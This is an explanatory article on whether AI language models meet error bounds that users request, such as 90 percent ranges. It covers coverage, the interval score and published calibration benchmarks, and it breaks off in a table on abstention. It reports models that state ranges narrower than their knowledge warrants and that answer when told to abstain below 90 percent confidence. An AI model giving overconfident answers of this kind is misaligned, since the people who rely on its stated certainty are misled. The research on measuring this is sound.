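# Can an AI reliably meet an error bound its user asks for?

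## What does it mean to ask for an error bound, and what counts as meeting it?

An error bound is a limit on how far an answer may lie from the truth, or on how often answers may be wrong. Engineers write one on a drawing as a plus-or-minus figure, pollsters print a margin of error, and people who use AI systems now ask for one in ordinary language. A large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) will respond to a request like "give me a range you are 90 percent sure of", but its reply may not meet that bound. Nobody can measure whether it does until the request has a definition.

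### Three requests

Suppose a user asks a model for a range that it is 90 percent sure contains a city's population. The 90 percent is the requested level, which statisticians call the nominal level. We write it as 1 − α, where α is the chance of a miss that the user will accept, here 0.1. The model returns a lower number l and an upper number u, and the reply meets the request if the true value y satisfies l ≤ y ≤ u with probability at least 1 − α.

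Or the user might type "give me an estimate within 5 percent". The user has then set a tolerance, ε = 0.05, and the model returns a single number ŷ. The estimate meets the request if |ŷ − y| ≤ ε|y|. For a city of 400,000 people, any estimate from 380,000 to 420,000 is close enough. This request includes no probability, so every estimate has to fall within the tolerance, and anyone can check a single reply by looking up the population. If the user adds a probability ("within 5 percent, and be 95 percent sure of it"), |ŷ − y| ≤ ε|y| has to hold with probability at least 1 − α.

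Asking for a range and asking for an answer within a fixed tolerance place different demands on a model that knows little. A model with only a vague idea of the population can honestly give a wide range, but when the user has fixed the tolerance, it must look the figure up or admit that it can't meet the tolerance.

The remaining request is "answer only if you are 90 percent sure", which also works for questions whose answers aren't numbers, such as who the city's mayor was in 1950. The user sets a threshold t, and the model has a candidate answer with probability p of being right. The model should give that answer if p ≥ t and otherwise abstain (decline to answer).

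This last request can also be read more loosely, as asking only that at least 90 percent of the delivered answers be correct (an accuracy target). Say a model answers 100 questions, with a 99 percent chance of being right on 60 of them and an 80 percent chance on the other 40. On average it gets 59.4 + 32 = 91.4 right, which meets the accuracy target, but the 40 answers with an 80 percent chance break the instruction as written. A model that meets the stricter reading also meets the looser one on average. A model that declines every question violates neither, so any report on such a request also needs the answer rate, the share of questions the model answered.

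### One reply and many

In the population example, the model replies that the city has between 350,000 and 450,000 people, and the census figure turns out to be 470,000. We can't tell from this one case whether the model failed, because even well-calibrated 90 percent ranges miss one time in ten. We would have learned little more from a hit, since a range that deserves only 50 percent confidence still hits half the time.

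It is also a bit unclear what the 90 percent refers to. The population of a city on a given day is a fixed number. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, call this uncertainty epistemic, because the fact is knowable in principle but the person answering doesn't know it. For a single such fact, "90 percent" describes a state of belief, and there is no frequency to check it against.

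Whether a forecaster's 90 percent ranges meet their stated bound can be checked over many questions. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value, and for 90 percent ranges it should be near 90 percent. Ten questions are far too few to check this. A well-calibrated forecaster gets all ten right about 35 percent of the time, while a forecaster whose "90 percent" ranges really cover 70 percent still gets nine or ten right about 15 percent of the time. With 100 questions, the well-calibrated forecaster expects 90 hits with a standard deviation of 3, so a count of 75 would be five standard deviations short, too far to plausibly blame on bad luck. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test in which language models forecast quantities in the news, used 1,000 questions, enough to bring the standard error down to about one percentage point. These calculations assume that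 the misses are independent. A hundred forecasts that all depend on the same stock market crash provide much less evidence about coverage than a hundred independent ones.

### Coverage of what?

A model can meet an error bound on average but miss it on hard questions. Suppose a model gives 90 percent ranges for 1,000 easy questions and 300 hard ones, and the ranges contain the truth for 99 percent of the easy questions and 60 percent of the hard ones. That gives 990 + 180 = 1,170 hits out of 1,300, or exactly 90 percent, so on average the model has done what the user asked. But a user who asks only hard questions gets ranges that miss 40 percent of the time. If the mix shifts to half easy and half hard, and the model's hit rate on each type stays the same, its overall coverage falls to 79.5 percent.

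Statisticians call the overall figure marginal coverage, and the figure within one kind of question conditional coverage. The two can differ in real data. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, asked psychology students for 50 percent ranges. For familiar quantities, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, the ranges contained the truth 49 percent of the time, almost exactly as requested. For unfamiliar ones, such as the area of Singapore, the figure was 29 percent. The students facing unfamiliar quantities did give wider ranges, but not wide enough. The upper end was typically 3.6 times the lower end, compared with 1.7 times for familiar quantities. Language models show a similar split in QuantSightBench, where coverage falls as the true values get larger.

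Ideally, the AI would meet the requested error bound on every kind of question. But the more narrowly the kinds are defined, the fewer questions each contains. At the limit, each kind contains one question, and a single reply can't show whether the bound was met. Someone therefore has to choose how to group the questions, preferably before seeing the results.

A worse problem with coverage is that a forecaster can reach any level of it with uninformative ranges. As Qin and Andriushchenko point out, a range from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the truth. A forecaster aiming for exactly 90 percent could get it by giving enormous ranges on nine questions out of ten and an obviously wrong one on the tenth, but those ranges would contain no information.

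Judging an interval therefore means considering its width as well as whether it contains the true value. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, give the example of a house that sells for $500,000, with one estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 and another of $200,000 to $800,000. Both ranges are centered on the price, but only the narrow one helps someone decide what to bid. They suspect that many people would still prefer the narrow range if the house had sold for $525,000, just outside it. That seems plausible, and it raises the question of how much narrower a range must be to make up for missing the true value.

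### The interval score

The usual answer is a formula known as the interval score, or Winkler score, after a 1972 paper by the statistician R. L. Winkler:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the truth lies outside the range)

The distance is zero if the range contains the truth, and lower scores are better. For a 90 percent range α is 0.1, so 2/α is 20, and missing by one unit costs as much as twenty units of extra width. Here are two ranges for the same quantity:

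| Range | Width | Score if the truth is 100 | Score if the truth is 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 20 | 20 | 220 |
| 70 to 130 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

At 120, the narrow range misses by 10 and scores 20 + 20 × 10 = 220. Which range is the better reply depends on how likely 120 was. If 100 and 120 are the only possibilities and 120 has probability p, the narrow range scores 20 + 200p on average, so it beats the wide one when p is below 0.2.

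The multiplier 2/α gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the range they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end u by a small amount d. The width grows by d, which adds d to the score, but whenever the truth lies above the range, the miss shrinks by d, which subtracts (2/α) × d. Raising u therefore lowers the expected score until the forecaster's probability that the truth lies above u falls to α/2. The same argument applies at the lower end. With α = 0.1, the range with the lowest expected score leaves 5 percent of the forecaster's probability above it and 5 percent below, which makes it the forecaster's own 90 percent range. Narrowing it to look knowledgeable or widening it to be safe makes the expected score worse.

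A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it for forecasts in general: a rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score, by the forecaster's own lights, than the forecaster's true belief. It is strictly proper if the true belief is the only report that does so well. (They treat scores as rewards, so their interval score carries a minus sign. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the recent literature has gone over to lower-is-better.)

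A score can easily look sensible without being proper. Suppose a score penalised width and added the same penalty for every miss, however large. On a very uncertain question, the width penalty for an adequate range might exceed the penalty for missing. The best-scoring reply would then be a single number, given in the expectation that it would miss. Gneiting and Raftery ran a simulation that shows how such behaviour affects the figures. They generated a series of numbers in which the current value determines how uncertain the next one is, and compared three methods of producing 95 percent ranges, with 100,000 ranges from each. The scores below have their sign reversed, so lower is better.

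| Recipe for the range | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true distribution, given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| One fixed range, whatever the current value | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| The smallest average width that still gives 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The recipes tie on coverage. When average width is also counted, the last one wins, even though it is a bad way to make ranges because it shrinks to a single point exactly when the next value is most uncertain. A fixed penalty for each miss, set at the right size, would produce the same ranges. The interval score correctly ranks the true distribution first.

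The interval score is in the units of the question, so in a mixed batch a question about national budgets would far outweigh one about bicycle spokes. Qin and Andriushchenko avoid this by taking logarithms first, which turns differences into ratios. Scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same questions, and a score of 60 is neither good nor bad in itself. A forecaster with narrow, well-centred ranges and 85 percent coverage can easily score better than one with wide ranges and 90 percent, so coverage is still the test of whether a model met the requested level. The interval score shows whether it did so with ranges too wide to be useful.

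### Where the bound comes from

A reply such as "90 to 110, with 90 percent confidence" reads the same however the model produced the range. The model may have just written it down, as it writes any other sentence. This is a stated bound, which rests only on the judgement of whoever stated it.

People have often done poorly at meeting stated bounds. Alpert and Raiffa (2013), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which first circulated in 1969, had people describe their uncertainty about unknown quantities such as American egg production. The 50 percent ranges should have contained half of the true values, but twice as many fell outside as inside. According to Block and Harper, feedback and a plea to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" raised the share inside from 33 to 43 percent. For 90 percent ranges, McKenzie and colleagues put the typical hit rate at between 30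 and 60 percent. They also found that experts did no better than novices, because the experts' ranges were closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, call this excess of certainty overprecision. People seem to show it even when they know their knowledge is limited. Soll and colleagues found that people are aware of the gaps in their knowledge but don't know how to widen their ranges to reflect them. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people who had just given 90 percent ranges guessed that far fewer, 50 percent for example, would contain the truth. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* sets out a defence of narrow ranges, which is that people value information, so a guest who says "5:30ish" is more helpful than one who says "between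 5 and 8". One reply is that this is fine for a dinner guest, but a person who asks for 90 percent has already said how much certainty they want. For requests to an AI system, that reply looks decisive.

A bound can also be calculated from data. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) starts from the human record just described. If people's 50 percent ranges contain the true value only 33 percent of the time, then under a normal distribution those ranges extend 0.43 standard deviations either side of the middle instead of the 0.67 they should. The forecaster therefore writes down a naive range, without trying to correct it, and stretches it by about 1.5 (on a logarithmic scale if the quantity has to be positive). In the post's example, a first range of 20,000 to 100,000 for the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady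 becomes 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was inside both. The stretch factor is based on evidence, unlike a bare statement of a bound, but the method assumes a normal distribution and a forecaster about as overconfident as the average person. If either assumption is wrong, the coverage will be wrong too.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) take a comparable approach with a language model, building a range from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. This brings coverage closer to the requested level in their tests, but they note that the method has no guarantee for a finite sample.

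Their other method does come with a guarantee. They take a calibration set of questions whose answers they already know and measure how far the truth fell outside the model's ranges. From those misses they compute a single correction and apply it to both ends of every new range. By a theorem, a new range then contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee comes from the procedure, so it holds even if the model is bad at judging its own uncertainty. The theorem does require exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new questions in with the calibration questions wouldn't change their joint distribution. The coverage it guarantees is also marginal, meaning that it is averaged over all questions. Ranges that contain the truth for 99 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones, in the proportions given earlier, would satisfy it.

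## When asked for a 90 percent range, how often does it contain the answer?

In published tests, AI models' 90 percent ranges usually contain the answer well under 90 percent of the time. The broadest test of recent models is QuantSightBench, from April 2026. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 language models for 90 percent ranges on its 1,000 forecasting questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with ranges that contained the answer 79.1 percent of the time.

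A program drafted the questions from news articles and kept those with a numerical answer that depended on uncertain events. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. Every model had a documented training cutoff before September 2025, so the answers should not have been in its training data. About a quarter of the questions concern business, finance and technology, and the rest cover topics including politics, transport, crime and sport.

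The models worked in three settings. They got either the bare question, or the question with some background information, or the question with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles as often as they liked. The main results come from the setting with search, which is closest to how people now use these systems. Eight of the eleven models are listed here:

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges, with search |
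|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, the standard error at these coverage rates is roughly 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Chance could easily reverse the order of models with similar scores, such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1, but it can't explain a shortfall of 11 points or more from the 90 percent target. A user who expects one miss in ten will see two in ten from the best model and almost four in ten from the worst.

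Coverage alone isn't enough to rank the models. GPT-5.1 has a clearly better interval score than GPT-5.4 at nearly the same coverage, so its ranges are more informative. Sonnet 4.5 has a poor score because its ranges are fairly wide and still miss the answer a third of the time.

### Are the questions really forecasts?

Qin and Andriushchenko print three sample questions, and a model could answer at least one of them by remembering or looking up the answer, without forecasting. It asks what annual climate finance developed nations have agreed to provide to developing countries by 2035, and the recorded answer is 300 (billion dollars). Governments agreed on that figure at the UN climate conference in Baku in November 2024, ten months before the question window opened.

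Another sample asks how many deaths authorities had confirmed by October 2025 in the crash of Air India Flight 171. The plane crashed in June 2025, so news articles from that summer could already have included the toll of 260. The remaining sample asks for the silver market's supply deficit for 2025, which is a suitably uncertain quantity. But the article that supplied the answer, 117.6 million ounces, appeared by January 2026. That seems early for a final count, so the figure may be an analyst's projection.

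If many of the 1,000 questions are look-ups, the published coverage is probably too high, because a model that knows a figure can capture it with a narrow range. Mistakes in the recorded answers would make coverage too low. If 5 percent of them were wrong and always fell outside the ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 85.5 percent instead of 90. Such mistakes could fully explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's result only if about 12 percent of the answers were wrong, and DeepSeek v3.2's only if nearly a third were. Three samples are too few to show how common either problem is, but a third seems far too many.

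### What raises or lowers coverage

Background information generally improved coverage, and search helped the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. The stronger closed models gained less, and two of them had lower reported coverage with search than with background information. GPT-5.1's coverage was 76.0 to 78.4 percent with background information and 74.6 percent with search, while Sonnet 4.5's was 69.9 to 72.7 percent and 68.0 percent, respectively. The differences are small, but one possible reason is that the models, like human experts, narrowed their ranges more than their extra knowledge justified.

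Many current models can spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer. Qin and Andriushchenko varied this for four models, with background information but no search:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.1% | 65.4% | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Medium | 78.4% | 69.7% | 71.4% | not offered |
| High | 76.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 65.0% |

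Opus 4.5's ranges contained the answer seven percentage points more often at high effort than at low. Its interval score also improved, so it didn't just make its ranges wider. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Changing the effort level can't be expected to close the gap, since even the best combination of model and effort fell more than 11 points short of 90 percent.

The size of the answer mattered more. For true values between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained over 80 percent of the answers. Above 100,000, most contained less than 65 percent, and several less than half. Grouping questions by their true answers exaggerates this difference, because the group of large answers includes those that were surprisingly large. But the groups span factors of ten, so the distortion should be minor. Users can usually guess the scale of an answer in advance, so they have reason to trust a range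 for the number of voters in a country less than one for the number of goals in a match.

Coverage also fell as the number of search rounds rose, from about 86 percent after one round to 65 percent after five. Models keep searching when a question is hard, so the searching itself probably didn't cause the drop. Before the answer is known, a user can still take many search rounds as a warning that the range is less likely to contain it.

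The models partly adjusted for difficulty. All of them gave wider ranges, relative to the size of the answer, on questions where the middle of the range was further from the truth, but they didn't widen them enough.

### Do ranges widen when the user asks for more certainty?

A forecaster's ranges should widen quite a lot as the requested confidence rises. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve, a 95 percent range is about 1.5 times as wide as an 80 percent range, and a 99 percent range is nearly 1.6 times as wide as a 90 percent one.

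Recent models respond to the requested level. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a range without naming a level, GPT-5.4's ranges contained the truth 68.2 percent of the time and Opus 4.6's 67.0 percent. Asking for 90 percent ranges raised these figures to 75.3 and 73.6 percent. Interval scores improved by about a third for both models, so users who want a range benefit considerably from stating a confidence level.

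Qin and Andriushchenko also asked GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80, 90 and 95 percent ranges. All three gave wider ranges at higher levels, but at every level the ranges contained the answer less often than requested, and the shortfall grew from 80 to 95 percent.

Older and smaller models hardly responded at all. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini how sure to be, at five levels from 60 to 95 percent. They used almost 7,000 questions with numerical answers, which they took from existing sets on company finances, medicine and general knowledge, and repeated each question several times. These are the hit rates for GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt:

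| Requested level | Company finances | Medicine | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17.0% | 60.4% | 68.9% |
| 70% | 16.1% | 59.8% | 68.0% |
| 80% | 18.3% | 60.6% | 68.1% |
| 90% | 19.0% | 60.4% | 68.2% |
| 95% | 21.1% | 60.3% | 67.1% |

On general knowledge, the model's ranges contained the answer equally often whether it was asked for 60 percent or 95 percent confidence, so it was too cautious at 60 percent and badly overconfident at 95 percent. Asking it to reason step by step raised the general-knowledge figures to around 80 percent, but they still didn't vary with the confidence requested. The finance figures are probably so low because the prompts, as Bahaj and colleagues describe them, contain the question but not the company report it refers to. Even without the report, the model could have answered with a very wide range.

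Bahaj and colleagues also found essentially no correlation between the requested level and the width of the range. This is weaker evidence than the flat hit rates, because the true answers in the general-knowledge set run from −128 to almost ten trillion. Differences that large between questions would hide any widening of the range on a single question.

FermiEval, a test from October 2025, found that coverage also barely changed when models were asked for higher levels. Epstein and colleagues gave small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok) 500 estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. They asked for 90, 95, 99 and 99.8 percent ranges. The 99 percent ranges contained the recorded answer about 65 percent of the time on average. For GPT-4o-mini, coverage was 63 percent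 at the 90 percent level, 59 at 95 and 64 at 99. Their conformal correction, which adjusts the ranges using a calibration set, brought coverage close to the requested levels.

Some of that shortfall may come from errors in the answer key. The answers in FermiEval are powers of ten, and the key gives 10¹³ for the pennies. But Pennsylvania covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny about 285 square millimetres, which makes roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ pennies. A model that gave a range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ would be right but would be scored as a miss. If many entries are wrong like this, coverage would level off below 99 percent even for a careful forecaster. It's hard to believe a third of the key is wrong, though, and the models' failure to widen their ranges needs another explanation.

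A small test in *FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) provides no evidence about whether models meet a request for 80 percent ranges, although the reported coverage is just above that level. Ghosh and Devarakonda asked six models for 80 percent ranges on the returns of three stocks on a single day in January 2025. They report coverage of 81 to 83 percent for models that made three forecasts each. Those figures can't be the share of ranges that contained the true return, because three forecasts can only give a coverage of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. They present the run, 33 forecasts in all, as a check that their software works.

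### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the flat coverage, which they call the perception tunnel. They suppose that a model could in principle work out a full probability distribution F for the answer, but on any one occasion behaves as if a slice of F were the whole distribution. The slice contains a share β of the total probability and starts at a random percentile I of F, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − β.

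The model then does its sums correctly within the slice. For a range with requested level 1 − α, it cuts off a share α/2 of the slice at each end. The lower end of the range sits at percentile I + βα/2 of F and the upper end at I + β(1 − α/2). The range therefore contains a share

β(1 − α/2) − βα/2 = β(1 − α)

of the full distribution. If F is itself well calibrated, that share is also the coverage. As the requested level approaches 100 percent, coverage approaches β and stops there, so Epstein and colleagues suggest reading β off the plateau. For GPT-4o-mini that gives about 0.65:

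| Requested level | Predicted coverage, β = 0.65 | Observed, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% |

The match at 99 percent is not evidence for the prediction, because β was chosen to produce it. At 90 percent, the prediction is 4.5 points too low, about two standard errors. Predicting 62 percent coverage at every requested level would fit these three numbers at least as well.

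Lower levels are a better test because the formula makes coverage proportional to the requested level. In Bahaj and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini's coverage on general knowledge was 68.2 percent at the 90 percent level, which implies a β of 0.76. The formula therefore predicts about 45 percent coverage at the 60 percent level, but actual coverage was 68.9 percent. The simpler explanation, that the number in the prompt had little effect on the model's ranges, seems to fit this model better.

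The hypothesis does a little better with the newer models in QuantSightBench. If a model covers 75 percent when asked for 90, and its uncertainty is bell-shaped, its ranges are 30 percent too narrow at that level. If they were 30 percent too narrow at every level, it would cover 63 percent at the 80 percent level and 83 percent at the 95 percent level, so its shortfall would shrink from 17 points to 12. The tunnel formula gives 67 and 79 percent, so the shortfall grows from 13 points to 16 as the requested level rises, and Qin and Andriushchenko found that it does grow. Stretching every range by one constant factor, as in the rule of thumb for human forecasters, would therefore correct too little at high levels.

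### Would asking many times recover the tails?

If the hypothesis is right, a user could correct for the tunnel by asking the same question repeatedly. Each reply would come from a different slice, so with β = 0.65 and a requested level of 90 percent, the lower ends of the ranges would be spread evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of F. The 5th percentile of those lower ends is one twentieth of the way along that spread, at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5. This is the 5th percentile of F, the correct lower end for a 90 percent range.

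This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. In general the lower ends start at percentile αβ/2 and spread over a width of 1 − β. Going a fraction α/2 along that spread gives

αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2

and β cancels out. The same argument works for the upper ends, where the user takes the 95th percentile. So the user doesn't need to know how narrow the tunnel is. But the user does have to take extreme values of the ends. Averaging the lower ends would give a value near the 21st percentile of F, and the averaged range would be about as overconfident as a single reply.

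Epstein and colleagues prove this but report no experiment testing it. Bahaj and colleagues combined three of GPT-4o-mini's replies to each question in several ways, which allows a rough check. Averaging three 90 percent ranges gave 64 percent coverage on general knowledge, slightly lower than a single range gave. Taking the lowest lower end and the highest upper end gave 76 percent. Both results are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

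The hypothesis also predicts by how much coverage should rise. Three random starting points between 0 and 1 − β lie, on average, half that distance apart from first to last, so merging three ranges should add (1 − β)/2 to the coverage. Working out β from the coverage of single ranges at the 90 percent level gives these predictions:

| Questions | One range | Three merged, predicted | Three merged, observed |
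|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68% | 80% | 76% |
| Medicine | 60% | 77% | 71% |
| Company finances | 19% | 58% | 35% |

The gain was smaller than predicted in all three cases, and much smaller where the model knew least. Either the replies resemble each other more than random slices should, or F itself is wrong and every reply shares an error that repetition cannot remove. Merging is also a poor substitute for the proper method, since a merged range grows with every extra reply and has no fixed level. Having the model combine the replies was even worse. When Bahaj and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini three earlier replies and asked for a better range, coverage on general knowledge fell from 68 percent to 59 percent.

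GPT-4o-mini's results also suggest that a single written range leaves out some of the model's uncertainty. Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the model's own probabilities, and these contained the answer far more often than the ranges it wrote out. At the 90, 95 and 99 percent levels, they covered 85, 89 and 90 percent of answers. The probabilities therefore captured much of the missing uncertainty, though the ranges still fell short, most of all at 99 percent.

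The actual method, which uses dozens of replies per question and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of their ends, is still untested, as is the assumption that slices start at evenly spread positions. Anyone with access to a current model could test both, but they would have to run every question many times.

### Hard questions and easy ones

A forecaster whose confidence varies less than its accuracy will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for it in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a study whose main analyses they registered in advance. Across all question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, and they were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on logic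 puzzles from a law school admission test but underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT.

Michael and colleagues describe that comparison as post hoc, which weakens it. If a set of questions counts as hard because accuracy on it is low, it will tend to show overconfidence almost automatically. So they built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could set. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The user sets the width of the range and the model supplies the probability, the reverse of a request for a 90 percent range. US government life tables give the true probability for any guess.

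The models were far too confident about narrow ranges and too cautious about wide ones. For a margin of one year, their average stated confidence was 34.2 percent, but their answers fell within the margin only 9.6 percent of the time. For a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5 and 92.0 percent.

The models behind this average differed greatly. Michael and colleagues class five of them as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those five stated an average confidence of 53.5 percent, when the true figure was 54.2 percent. The other six stated 66.5 percent, when the true figure was 52.8 percent. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty, on a scale where 1 means that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the others 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 was the worst, at 0.996.

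Reasoning has not solved the problem. QuantSightBench tested newer models, several of them at high reasoning effort, and they still missed the 90 percent target by more than ten points. Life tables are public and models may well have seen them in training, so LifeEval mostly tests whether a model can turn a known distribution into a probability. QuantSightBench requires a model to estimate how far off its guess about something like next month's news is likely to be, and no published table gives that.

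Whether models are overconfident or underconfident also depends on the subject. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate 178 statistics that are unlikely to appear in print, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models, which included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, gave a probability distribution for each statistic rather than a range at a fixed level. For a well-calibrated bell curve, 80 percent of true values should lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. On startup funding, even the best models needed about three standard deviations to cover 80 percent of true values, so their stated uncertainty was less than half of what it should have been. They were also overconfident on health data, but underconfident on salaries. Changing the instructions, the randomness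 of the output or the way of asking made no real difference.

Models did worst when asked to predict how well algorithms would perform. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) tested four algorithms that search for cause and effect in data, running each 100 times on 13 data sets. They then asked eight models for the range in which each of four performance measures would fall. The ranges contained the true average only 15.9 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 39.4 percent, about half its coverage in QuantSightBench.

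Those numbers are bad, but they don't measure how well models meet a requested level. Only one of the three prompts mentioned a level (95 percent), and Venkatesh and colleagues averaged the ranges from all three before scoring them. They also point out that seven of the eight models did worse than random ranges, which contained the answer 36.5 percent of the time. That comparison is less damning than it sounds, because random ranges are often very wide, and scoring coverage without width rewards wide ranges. A range between two random points on a scale from 0 to 1 contains a value at the middle of the scale half the time. The more useful finding is that the models' coverage on artificial data sets fell from 20 percent for the smallest sets to 6 percent for the largest, even though the models gave much wider ranges for the large ones.

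### Models released since mid-2026

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is the only interval test available for the newest models. It gave 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, simulated data sets and a computer to analyse them on. Some tasks asked for the average effect of a treatment with a 95 percent interval. This differs slightly from asking a model to judge a range, because the model could calculate the interval from the data, which ought to make the level easier to meet.

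All 12 models fell short of 95 percent coverage, both on an exam modelled on realistic problems and on a harder one. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too narrow. GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rate on both exams for questions with a definite answer, such as whether the data could settle the question. But it came fourth overall on the harder exam because it did worse on intervals than on estimates.

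In one task, the true effect was 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 on three separate runs. Several reasonable methods of analysis gave very different answers, and the models chose one anew on each run. GPT-6 Astra gave a good interval on two runs and got the maximum penalty on the other. A standard formula for a 95 percent interval accounts for chance variation in the data but not for the choice of method, so it leaves out some of the uncertainty. Running the analysis several times would have revealed that uncertainty here, but it would not have helped in another task, where every model arrived at the same wrong estimate on every run.

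Published tests of ranges that a model has to judge go up to the generation of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None has turned up for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models tend to have better coverage than older ones, so these three may well do better than 79 percent. But coverage rose only 0.7 points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and reaching 90 percent would take a much larger gain.

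## Does a model obey "answer only if you are 90 percent sure"?

Models usually do not obey this instruction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, told four leading models from 2025 to abstain whenever their answer had less than a 90 percent chance of being right. Each model was wrong on at least one in five of the questions it answered. A model that followed the instruction and judged its own answers well would have been wrong on fewer than one in ten. Smaller models do worse, and some hardly react to the number in the prompt.

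### A scoring rule for the prompt

Most AI benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, with 20.6 percent right to GPT-5-mini's 16.0 percent, but it got 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got only 20.8 percent wrong because it declined to answer the rest.

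The same team had proposed a remedy in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which is to write the threshold t into the prompt together with a matching penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p is above t. Declining scores 0, so the model should answer above that threshold and decline below it.

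At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so one error cancels nine correct answers. A model that gets nine right and one wrong ends up with 0, the same as if it had declined all ten questions. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and over 100 SimpleQA questions GPT-5-mini would lose about 5 points and o4-mini about 56. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which would make answering worthwhile from a probability of two thirds.)

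The 2026 paper mainly uses another wording, in which a right answer earns 1, declining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Answering then earns p on average, so the break-even point is still p = t. This is the original rule on a different scale, because subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t). All scores below use the original scale, where declining every question gives 0.

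Over many questions, the average score works out as

answer rate × (accuracy − t)/(1 − t)

where accuracy is the share of right answers among those given. The score is therefore positive whenever the model meets the looser reading of the request, that at least 90 percent of the delivered answers be right. To get the best score, though, it has to follow the strict reading. Take the earlier example of 60 questions on which a model has a 99 percent chance of being right and 40 on which it has an 80 percent chance. If it answers all 100, it gets 91.4 right and 8.6 wrong on average, which scores 91.4 − 77.4 = 14 points. If it declines the 40 it is less sure of, it scores 59.4 − 5.4 = 54.

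### Four leading models

Kalai and colleagues put the rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the SimpleQA questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reprints their scores for the two higher thresholds:

| Model | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 | Highest possible accuracy at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
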